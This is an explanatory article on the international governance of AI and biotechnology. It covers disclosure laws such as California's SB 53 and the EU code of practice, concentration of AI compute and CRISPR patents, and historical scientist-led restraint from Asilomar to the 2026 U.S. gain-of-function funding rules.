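# International Oversight of Powerful Biotechnology and AI: Transparency and Who Holds Control

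## What do transparency and control mean for AI and biotechnology?

International oversight of biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the treaties, laws, declarations and informal understandings through which governments, companies and scientists try to keep powerful tools from causing large-scale harm. Biotechnology here means the engineering of living things, above all gene editing, which alters an organism's DNA, and gene synthesis, which builds DNA to order. In AI, the main concern is frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable. No single body oversees either field. *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (Patrick and Barton, 2024) describes the biological side as a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping treaties, organisations and industry groups. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex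 to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted a similar arrangement for AI. Many of the duties in these arrangements are to disclose information, as when a company publishes its safety tests or a government declares its laboratories.

### Dual use

A tool is dual-use if the same knowledge, materials or equipment can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. Gain-of-function research is a much-debated example in biology. Scientists alter a microbe, usually a virus, to give it a new ability or strengthen an existing one. This work can help them understand infection and prepare for a pandemic, but it can also make the microbe more dangerous. In AI, a model that is good at finding software flaws is dual-use because engineers use it to fix the flaws and criminals can use it to break into systems.

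Patrick and Barton trace dual use back to the hand axe. In their view, gene editing and synthetic biology stand apart because of the number of people misuse could kill. Dual use makes oversight difficult because it rules out the simplest kind of rule, a ban on the object. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) therefore forbids biological agents only when they have no peaceful purpose, so a vaccine maker may keep a microbe that a weapons programme may not. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026), a review of the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's book on global AI governance, reports a similar worry about AI. Maas doubts that governments can usefully ban techniques, partly because so many are dual-use, and would look at what a system can do. Outsiders have much more trouble observing a purpose or a capability than counting objects, so they ask the holder to tell them.

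### Four kinds of transparency

Transparency means giving others information about what one holds, does or plans. It matters a great deal who those others are.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, requires developers of advanced AI models to disclose safety information publicly. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a safety framework that states which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

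Confidential reporting gives information to a regulator but not to the public. Under the same Californian law, a large developer must give the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. Only staff who need to know may see the summaries, and the state's public records law does not apply to them. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office, normally within 15 days. The public gets an anonymised digest of these reports each year, starting in 2027.

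The European Union also sorts its transparency duties by audience. Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*, a law firm's guide to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, lists technical documentation for the EU's AI Office, information for companies that build products on a model, and material for the public. How much to make public became a point of dispute. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reported that several members of the European Parliament had complained that the Commission allowed last-minute cuts to the code's public transparency provisions. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?* called for public reporting requirements that the code lacked.

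Declarations between states are the main form of transparency under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Members must send one another a yearly return, called a confidence-building measure, which no outsider checks. The forms cover research centres, biological defence programmes, disease outbreaks, legislation, past weapons work and vaccine factories, according to *Confidence Building Measures*, a web page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Every member can read every return, but each government decides whether to make its own public. In *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues list this restricted access among the system's weaknesses, along with low participation and doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate.

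Inspection differs from other forms of transparency because outsiders look for themselves. It is the usual means of verification, in which outsiders check that a declaration is true and that a state or firm keeps its commitments. The returns that states file under the Biological Weapons Convention fall well short of verification. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a report on the treaty's working group, records broad agreement that the returns hold too little detail for anyone to judge compliance from them. Analysts disagree about whether confidence-building and verification are separate activities or points on one scale. The idea of a scale has some merit, since an inspector needs a declaration to check against, but a state can file returns for decades without getting any closer to verification.

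Of the examples here, the EU has gone furthest in regulating AI by law. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand information and access to a model, or order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The United States has also arranged for the government to review frontier models before release, but Chesterman notes that companies take part voluntarily and that the government classifies its benchmarking process. The public may therefore learn almost nothing from these reviews, even if officials learn a lot.

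So a company described as "transparent" may be open to its regulator but not yet to the public. Suppose a large developer in California uses a powerful new model in its own research for some months before selling it. During those months, it sends the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. When it releases the model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. The company has met its duties throughout, although the public receives a summary only at release. The legislature chose this arrangement deliberately. Its analysis of the bill lists an amendment that removed assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and made them confidential.

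### Three kinds of control

Control over building a tool is the power to decide whether it is built and in what form. Chesterman finds that a few private companies decide what frontier AI to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it. Governments can still influence this stage by restricting its inputs. American export controls on advanced chips, for example, limit who can train a frontier model, regardless of their talent or money.

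Control over access is the power to decide who may use the finished tool. Under managed access, a developer gives a powerful system only to users it has checked, often with different levels of use. A developer that releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run, permanently gives up most of this control. In biotechnology, companies that make DNA to order have a similar power when they screen what customers ask for. Governments can also restrict access. In January 2025, the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of certain closed models, but the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it.

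Control over the rules is the power to decide what builders and users are allowed to do. Some states have far more of this power than others. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations count in which only the seven members of the G7 were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred other countries were party to none.

Different parties can hold these powers over the same tool. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic had a public dispute because Anthropic's chief executive asked that its model Claude not be used for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic had built the model and wanted a say over its uses, while the department was part of the government that makes the laws Anthropic operates under. Wide access also does not imply wide control, since anyone with a browser may be able to use a chatbot whose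 maker alone decides when to alter or withdraw it. Control is concentrated when few firms or states decide what is built, who may use it and under which rules.

### What norms, commitments, laws and treaties can compel

A norm is a shared expectation about acceptable conduct, which may or may not be written into law. Those who break it risk only disapproval, lost partners and a damaged reputation. International bodies often write norms down without giving them legal force, and lawyers call the result soft law. One example is UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which all 193 UNESCO member states adopted, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

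A voluntary commitment is narrower, because a named party makes a specific promise. In July 2023, seven leading AI companies promised the Biden administration, among other things, to test the security of their systems. A company that breaks such a promise may be embarrassed, but no regulator can fine it. When California's legislators passed SB 53, they found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, and that some reported too little, or too inconsistently, to protect the public. The law requires large developers to have these frameworks but, unusually, lets each one write its own. The developer must comply with what it has written and may not make materially false statements about doing so. It may also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law leaves the level of safety largely to the developer.

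National law can impose fines, allow inspections of premises and take products off the market, but only where the state's courts and officials can enforce it. Its effect also depends on the size of the penalties. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is 0.2% of the annual revenue above which the law's strictest duties apply.

A treaty binds the states that join it, but it reaches companies and laboratories only when those states pass and enforce their own laws. If a state ignores its obligations, other states have to decide how to respond. The ban on biological weapons is binding in this sense but has no inspection body. International rules for AI are mostly even weaker. Chesterman observes that in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN member states committed to bringing their digital legislation into line with international law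 but merely "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights.

The Carnegie Endowment argues that treaties take painstaking negotiation and would be out of reach for many AI questions in the short and medium term. Governments should therefore expect to start with declarations and norms, which compel little, and let institutions absorb them gradually. Chesterman accepts that human rights developed this way, with wide participation first and deep obligations later. But he doubts there will be enough time to do the same for AI, and he thinks major changes in international institutions have generally needed a crisis.

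### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard account of when to regulate a technology in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, governments could still steer it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, the technology is entrenched and control is "costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote from the book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Chesterman gives examples of acting too early and too late. The United States restricted stem-cell research in 2001 and fell behind, while governments left social media alone for two decades and now struggle with the damage.

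Legal scholars add the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legislatures and courts to keep up with technological change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies both ideas to generative AI, which produces text or images. Many of its risks became apparent only after companies had widely deployed it. Collingridge thought late control was expensive, but *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that in a complex system, where one failure sets off others, late control may not work at all, however good the information has become. Knowledge alone is also not enough for control. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a government also needs technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support.

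*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, which is largely about ways around it. He advised societies to keep several technical options open, favour decisions that they could later correct, manage entrenchment, and reduce the dogmatism of experts. He also argued that a system of many small units leaves more room to change course than one that depends on a few very large units with specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure, which is a difficult standard for frontier AI to meet.

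Disclosure rules fit his advice fairly well. They produce information early, and a legislature can tighten or repeal them fairly easily. SB 53 also provides for correction by requiring California's Department of Technology to reconsider each year whether the law's definitions still match the technology. But disclosure addresses only the lack of knowledge. If regulators learn of a danger but lack the authority or political backing to act, the technology still becomes entrenched.

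### Where the two fields differ

Training a frontier model takes specialised chips and electricity on a scale that is hard to conceal, and Chesterman writes that the crucial computing resources are concentrated in a few firms and jurisdictions. Governments can stop chips at a border, and California could set a threshold of computing operations in its statute. Biotechnology offers governments fewer such means of control. Patrick and Barton recall that the first sequencing of the human genome took thirteen years and $2.7 billion; by 2024 a laboratory could do it in under a day for $600. Individuals and private groups also increasingly have sophisticated gene-editing tools, and a small laboratory that misuses them may look like any other from the outside.

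The contrast has limits. A large data centre is evidence that someone is doing a lot of computing, but it doesn't show what the resulting model can do. Running a finished model also takes far less hardware than training it. California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose catastrophic risks that the current threshold would miss.

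The two fields are also funded differently. Universities and government institutes do much of the research on dangerous microbes with public funds, and a funder can attach conditions to a grant. But funders still rely on researchers to report what happens. In 2016 a graduate student at Washington University, working alone on a vaccine, pricked her finger with a needle and caught chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease. She reported the accident to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, only after her diagnosis. Frontier AI developers are mostly private companies that answer to investors, so a government that wants information from them has to pass a law or ask them to volunteer it. The difference is narrowing as biology research also moves into companies. The biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks partnered with Google Cloud in 2023 to develop AI models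 for biological engineering, and in 2024 EvolutionaryScale, a company founded by former Meta researchers, announced a model that generates new proteins.

### Secrecy, disclosure and restriction

Secrecy lets the people who control a dangerous tool hide its abuse. In 1979 anthrax from an illicit Soviet weapons plant killed about seventy people in Sverdlovsk, and Moscow concealed the outbreak. But disclosure can also spread the danger, because a full account of how a microbe became more harmful, or of what a model produced under testing, is useful to anyone who wants to do harm. Patrick and Barton note that many experts used to dismiss the idea of terrorists building a virus from its genetic sequence, but that the spread of scientific knowledge and the rise of AI may now warrant a reassessment.

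Restricting a tool and the related information to people who have passed a check can keep the tool from attackers. It also keeps it from competitors, poorer states and independent researchers who might have tested the holder's claims, and it can strengthen the position of the existing holders. These holders also tend to decide what is too dangerous to publish. SB 53, for example, lets a developer initially decide what to redact from its published documents to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or its own trade secrets. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

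## Who controls the most powerful AI and biotechnology today?

Control over AI is most concentrated in chipmaking and becomes less concentrated closer to the finished models. Companies get computing capacity, or "compute", by installing thousands of chips in data centres. Biotechnology has no comparable hardware bottleneck, and the strongest positions there depend on patents, manufacturing know-how and government approvals.

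### Chips and computing clusters

One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Chips designed by the American company Nvidia account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest with their own designs. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that China's Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, the figure could be around 1% by 2028.

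*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems built from these chips, each with at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it began operating. In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of their total performance and China about 15%. Companies' share of the performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. Cost explains much of the change. The Colossus system of Elon Musk's company xAI cost an estimated $7 billion, compared with about $600 million each for the two most expensive government machines.

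The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the private share may be even higher than the dataset shows. Pilz and colleagues gave no shares for individual companies because their coverage was too uneven, with about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. China's share appeared to reach about 40% in early 2022, but they could not tell whether the rise was real or a result of missing data.

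Epoch AI has since traced chips through customs records, which is possible because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging. It found that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the findings. China had about 18% of the chips by number, but many were weaker models. Pilz and colleagues' figure of 15% for China came from a sample of working machines, while Epoch AI's 10% came from tracking deliveries, so the difference does not show a decline.

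The Chinese figures are the least certain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for China as lower bounds. American export controls bar China from buying the best chips, and uncertainty about how many are smuggled in adds to the doubt. Analysts compare chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak rate of calculation. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. It puts its median estimate, 660,000, at roughly 3% of the world's stock. The highest estimate is about 8% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold by then.

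Counting sites gives a different picture from measuring compute. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* reports an Oxford University count in which American companies run 87 AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Chinese companies run about 30% of these hubs, but only three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres are in China (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). The compute figures are the better guide for frontier training.

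### Owners, users and investors

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25%. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad.

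The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the leading developers were using in December 2025. Its median estimates, in H100-equivalents, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million for Musk's company, now SpaceXAI. The ranges around these estimates are wide, and OpenAI's overlaps heavily with DeepMind's.

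Together the five developers used about 6 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of the chips sold. The rest served cloud customers, advertising, recommendation systems and other uses, and some were not yet running, according to an informal estimate by Epoch AI. So the companies that build frontier models do not control most of the world's AI compute. They depend on other companies that rent them computing capacity, some of which are also rivals. Google rents chips to Anthropic while competing with it, and SpaceX has begun renting capacity to both companies.

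Some ownership of AI compute is hard to establish. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that data-centre developers or outside investors may co-own compute that it credits to one technology company. It can label the owners of a significant minority of the world's chips only as "Other".

Industry produces more than 90% of leading AI models, according to Stanford's index, as reported by the Taipei Times (2026). Pilz and colleagues found that American companies developed or helped develop 338 of the 476 notable models in Epoch AI's database and trained 18 of the 25 largest. They also cite a finding that academic institutions' share of large-scale models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. That decline matters for oversight because universities have supplied much of the independent scrutiny of AI.

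Money is at least as concentrated as compute. The five hyperscalers' capital expenditures were $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than double a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a paper for investors, cites a Goldman Sachs projection of $764 billion for the same five companies in 2026, against $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. It puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. This comparison understates China's effort because much of its money comes through state-backed funds.

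A new AI developer would have to match its rivals' enormous spending. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Even Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now need outside money because they spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in. That dependence gives lenders and shareholders some say over how fast they build.

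### Biotechnology

DNA synthesis is the closest biological counterpart to chip-making, since many laboratories buy their DNA from specialist companies. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that screens orders, says its members have about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. This is the group's own estimate, and it combines American, European and Chinese companies, so it shows little about the power of any one of them. But it suggests that a rule shared by a few dozen suppliers could cover most of the market.

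In gene editing, control comes through patents. CRISPR is a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. The Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard has fought the University of California and its partners for more than a decade over who invented the use of CRISPR in plant and animal cells. The US patent office sided with the Broad in 2022, and an appeals court sent part of that decision back for reconsideration in May 2025. Both sides had already licensed their claims. The Broad gave Editas Medicine exclusive rights for human therapies but kept the option of licensing other companies for genes Editas was not pursuing. The University of California licensed its claims to Caribou Biosciences, which passed the rights for human therapies to Intellia Therapeutics. Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of the scientists on the Californian side, licensed hers to CRISPR Therapeutics, which she co-founded.

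A few universities and young companies could therefore decide who developed medicines with CRISPR, a tool that thousands of laboratories were using for research. When Vertex and CRISPR Therapeutics won approval for the first CRISPR medicine in 2023, Vertex still paid Editas $50 million upfront for a patent licence. The patents also let the Broad, a private institute, set rules for how companies used CRISPR. Its 2016 licence to the seed company Monsanto forbade gene drives, which spread a trait through a wild population, and sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy again each year. The Broad could include these limits or leave them out without any legislature's approval.

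Mergers have left fewer companies in control of commercial seed. ChemChina bought Syngenta in 2017, Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018, and the merged seed businesses of Dow and DuPont became Corteva in 2019. The US Department of Agriculture found that Bayer and Corteva together supplied more than half of the maize and soybean seed sold to American farmers from 2018 to 2020. Sales shares like these overstate companies' control in countries where farmers save and exchange much of their own seed.

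Two messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for making a viral protein, came into wide use during COVID-19. Pfizer and BioNTech made one, and Moderna made the other. In October 2020, Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but it did not teach other manufacturers its methods, and few could have made the vaccine quickly without them. The companies still relied heavily on governments. The United States paid for much of Moderna's development, regulators decided when each vaccine could go on sale, and from January 2021 the European Union required manufacturers to get permission before exporting doses. Governments have had no such control over the release of frontier AI models, which need no approval in most countries.

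### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

Economists summarise concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). They take each participant's percentage share, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of market shares, so large shares count much more than small ones. A monopolist scores 10,000 (100²), and a hundred equal firms score 100. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, though they set that threshold for firms, not countries.

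Using the shares Pilz and colleagues found, the United States contributes 75² = 5,625 and China 15² = 225, for a total of 5,850. The remaining 10% adds at most 100, if one country holds all of it. Epoch AI's later figures give 72² + 10² = 5,284, plus at most 324 for the other 18%. The two results are close even though the methods differ. In the first half of 2026, the American share alone would contribute 78² = 6,084.

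The same arithmetic applies to companies. Google's 25% share contributes 625. The other four hyperscalers together hold about 46%, which adds 529 if their shares are equal and more if they are not.

| Layer of AI | Largest shares | HHI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making leading chips | TSMC, almost all | Close to 10,000 | Stanford HAI |
| Designing chips, by compute | Nvidia, over 60% | Above 3,600 | Stanford HAI |
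| Location of compute added since 2022 | United States 72%, China 10% | 5,284 to 5,608 | Epoch AI |
| Ownership of compute, end of 2025 | Google 25%, four others 46% together | Above about 1,150 | Epoch AI |

AI compute looks moderately concentrated by ownership but close to a monopoly by country. Although the index treats the five hyperscalers as independent, the US government has authority over all of them and could issue an order that binds them on the same day.

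It also leaves out dependence on a common supplier. Rival chip designers all rely on TSMC, so an earthquake or blockade in Taiwan would hurt them all at once. The effect would be uneven, and Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Renting causes a similar problem, since a developer may use a large share of compute but own almost none of what it uses.

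The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, depends on which firms are counted in the market. If the five developers are the whole market, their compute use gives an HHI of about 2,200, but any five firms would score at least 2,000. The index also measures shares of compute, not amounts. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total grows about 3.3 times a year, so a firm with a constant share has more than ten times as much compute after two years. If a dangerous capability needs a fixed amount of compute, more firms will be able to reach it even while the index stays the same.

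### What states and companies can each do

Chesterman compares the kinds of power that states and frontier developers hold, whereas the index compares amounts. States can regulate markets, control strategic inputs and impose costs on companies. Frontier developers decide what to build and release, and they hold the infrastructure and expertise that effective regulation depends on. A regulator with the power to fine a company may therefore still have to ask it how its model works. In his view, neither side has much reason to use its power for a common purpose.

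Chesterman faults Maas for treating companies mainly as participants in institutions that states run. He argues that "a handful of men" control the main bottlenecks in frontier AI, which are compute, cloud services, model development and deployment. He adds that much of the economy now depends on these companies' success. Figures from Understanding AI support this point. The five hyperscalers' capital spending was 2.3% of American GDP over the first nine months of 2026, up from 1.33% in 2025. A government that slowed these companies would quickly feel the economic effects.

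But the companies need things that governments control, including electricity, land and planning permission. Voters cannot remove the companies' chief executives, but they can elect lawmakers who will regulate the companies. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, after many candidates campaigned against data centres, and Understanding AI expects the party to put AI regulation near the top of its agenda.

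Washington's control over chip supplies also gives it power over other governments. Pilz and colleagues note that it could cut off supplies to a foreign state's computing project if the project threatened America's lead. Few other states have comparable power. According to GZERO Media, most countries without large AI infrastructure of their own face a choice between American and Chinese technology. A foreign company's decision to withdraw a service may affect such a country more than any law its own parliament could pass.

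Powerful states do not always use their power to restrain a technology. Chesterman observes that, in the long international talks on autonomous weapons, governments tended to become less willing to accept even non-binding limits as they became more able to deploy the weapons.

### How secure is the lead?

The leading AI companies often change places. On Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, first place passed from OpenAI to Anthropic in March 2024, and models from Google and xAI had also held it within about a year. Heffernan reports that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 1,503 points to 1,464. Under the site's rating formula, voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The changes in first place show real competition, though mostly among companies that were already large or very well funded.

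Prices have also fallen steeply. Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that the price of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (fragments of text) between November 2022 and October 2024. A monopolist would have had little reason to pass on so much of the saving. But these prices are for a fixed level of ability, and paying less gives users no say over what developers build next.

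The best evidence against entrenchment is the entry of Chinese and open-weight developers. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai all have highly ranked models, and Chinese models have often led by volume on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Small models have improved too, so a lead in compute does not bring an equal lead in ability. Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several benchmarks because its makers chose their training data more carefully.

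It is less clear how independent the entrants are. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should put the United States about 13 months ahead, but that its actual lead was around 6.5 months. It attributed the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. If that is right, some of the entrants' progress depends on access to the leaders' products, which the leaders can try to restrict. A joint American and British assessment also found Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest American models at cyber tasks, the kind of dual-use ability that worries governments most.

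Despite their popularity, China's six leading AI firms still earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, so they have far less to spend on the next generation of models.

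## Can scientists restrain dangerous biotechnology through their own norms?

Colleagues, grant committees and journal editors usually learn of a risky biology experiment long before a legislature does. Since 1974, biologists have used this early knowledge to ask one another to postpone certain experiments, withhold some results from publication, or not create certain organisms. Most have been willing to postpone experiments but much less willing to withhold results, and one researcher ignored the agreement against creating gene-edited babies.

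### How a professional norm gains force

A norm has more force when the people behind it can withhold money, approval or publication. Funders have the most leverage, through the conditions on their grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, put altered genes into two patients abroad without his university's approval. He lost a federal grant and gave up his post as head of his division. From July 2027, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) will require grantees to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow national screening rules, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*.

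Universities review experiments before they start. A university that does genetic engineering with NIH support must have a biosafety committee and must report significant accidents, usually within thirty days but immediately in more serious cases (NIH, 2026). Journals control publication, on which careers depend, but editors usually see a paper only after the experiment is over. A registry, or public list of studies, can reveal a worrying project earlier if the researcher registers it. Concern for reputation can restrain scientists who aren't bound by American grant conditions, though it has less effect on someone who expects to become famous for breaking the rule.

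### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying a gene from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. Paul Berg of Stanford University postponed one such experiment after colleagues objected. In a July 1974 letter in *Science*, he and ten others asked researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxin or antibiotic-resistance genes and on putting DNA from animal viruses into them. They also asked NIH to write guidelines.

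The letter had no legal force, but Berg later described compliance as universal, and no breach of the pause is known. In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with laboratory precautions that became stricter as the estimated hazard rose. For some work, researchers would have to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits. In 1976 NIH turned the scheme into guidelines that bound the laboratories it funded. It began to relax them in 1978, as the feared accidents failed to happen.

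Scientists gave up little at Asilomar, since most expected to be back at work within a year or two. They also had reason to fear that Congress would write harsher rules if they did nothing. Compliance slipped once detailed rules replaced the pause. In 1977 a team in San Francisco used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified, and had to destroy the results.

The guidelines have lasted for half a century, with many revisions. In August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed to replace them with a policy that would also cover natural disease agents and toxins, and to cut paperwork for low-risk work. Comments closed on 19 October.

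### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin reported that altered viruses could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. They wanted to know whether a pandemic strain could arise in nature. Critics feared an accident and an information hazard, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the risk that arises from spreading true information.

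In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions of two flu papers without the methods. The journals delayed the papers and asked for a way to send the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, but nobody set one up. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such experiments, which they later extended to a year. A World Health Organization (WHO) meeting made up largely of flu specialists then favoured full publication. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its recommendation on both, by 12 votes to 6 in Fouchier's case. Both papers had appeared in full by June.

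The flu researchers kept their pause, but the attempt to withhold the methods failed. By the time the editors had to decide, Fouchier had already described his results at a conference, and the manuscripts had gone out to reviewers. Editors can do little at that stage. The Dutch government had more power and made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*.

The American government responded with its own rules. A March 2012 policy allowed it to classify risky research or end its funding if milder measures were not enough (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013) described new funding requirements for work on H5N1 and 14 other agents. From 2015, federally funded scientists also had to alert their institutions to possible dual-use problems with the same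 15 agents, according to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*.

Anthony Fauci, then head of the American infectious-disease institute, defended the experiments by arguing that a pandemic was more likely to start in nature than in a laboratory. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *The Fauci factor*, replies that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits before the work began, and that virologists have never predicted a pandemic. His first point is stronger, because a funder could have asked for the risk analysis before paying for the experiments. The second is weaker because fourteen years is a short time to judge predictions about rare events.

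### From a funding pause to a funding ban

In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories, the Obama administration stopped funding new gain-of-function work on flu and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department began reviewing such proposals itself. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation summarised an article by two scientists who thought the principles were reasonable but the review process was too weak. The department kept its reviewers' names secret and sent them only a handful of projects.

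The Biden administration issued a broader policy in May 2024, due to take effect a year later. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for tighter control, gave it an A minus but regretted that the government would not give the public detailed information about risky projects. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and to draft stricter rules. The NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, said that the public could now refuse such risks. But Reason (2025) noted that the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy.

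The new U.S. rules came on 20 July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for research that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. These outcomes include making an agent more transmissible and re-creating an extinct one. Earlier rules were based on a list of named agents or on the potential to cause a pandemic, but the new ones cover any biological agent that can cause harm.

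Researchers must first assess their own proposals and attest to the result in writing. If a project might qualify as dangerous, a university committee of at least five experts helps assess it, and a new federal body reviews it before it is funded. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the attestations that report no concern. A researcher whose work unexpectedly turns dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Researchers who fail to report, and their universities, can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The ban does not cover purely computational work, including software that designs new agents, unless it involves foreign institutions or people on a government list.

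Bhattacharya presented the new body as a way to stop funders from judging their own work, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. That overstates its independence, because the funding agencies set it up, officials sit on it, and it only makes recommendations to those agencies. The Texas A&M Bush School's *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025) had called for an agency separate from every department that funds, conducts or promotes such research.

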